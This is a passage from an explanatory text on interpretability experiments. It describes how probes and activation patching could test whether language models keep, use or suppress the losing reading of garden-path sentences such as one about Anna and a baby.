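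If the losing reading remained decodable but went unused, that would count against a predictor that keeps only what it needs. It would fit the workspace prediction that a losing reading remains detectable but has little effect on what the model reports. It would also fit a more mundane explanation, that attention copies information from "baby" and training doesn't penalise keeping it because it does no harm. To check this, researchers could replace the vector at "baby" with the one from the comma version. If the score at "crib" then fell to −2.0, the information at later words had been copied from "baby". Evidence for a workspace would also require the losing reading to have some local effect, such as making words about babies' clothes more probable without changing the answer about Anna.

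If the model instead said "yes" 30 percent of the time before the removal and 12 percent after it, the model would still be using the losing reading. That could explain some of the wrong answers to follow-up questions. It would also be evidence against the model being an ideal predictor or having a workspace that admits only the winning reading.

**Suppression below baseline** would be the hardest result to explain as weighing evidence. The baseline sentence contains all the garden-path sentence's evidence against the object reading, plus the comma as further evidence, so an ideal predictor should never give that reading a lower weight in the garden-path sentence. Suppression would fit Marcel's idea that the mind inhibits the word senses it rejects, and workspace theories in which the winner suppresses its competitors.

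Language models can suppress things they have ruled out, as the removed jar shows, but the suppression can be too broad. When Tang and colleagues told CodeLlama-13B to remove a hat from a box that didn't contain it, the model suppressed the hat everywhere, omitting it in 84 percent of cases from its answer about the box that did contain it. A low score for the reading in which Anna dresses the baby could have a similarly general cause, because Ding's models predicted fewer objects after a surprising sentence. Researchers could check by adding a second clause with another ambiguous verb and a new noun. If the probe's score for the new noun as an object falls just as far, the model now predicts fewer objects in general. If only the score for "the baby" falls, the model has suppressed the losing reading.
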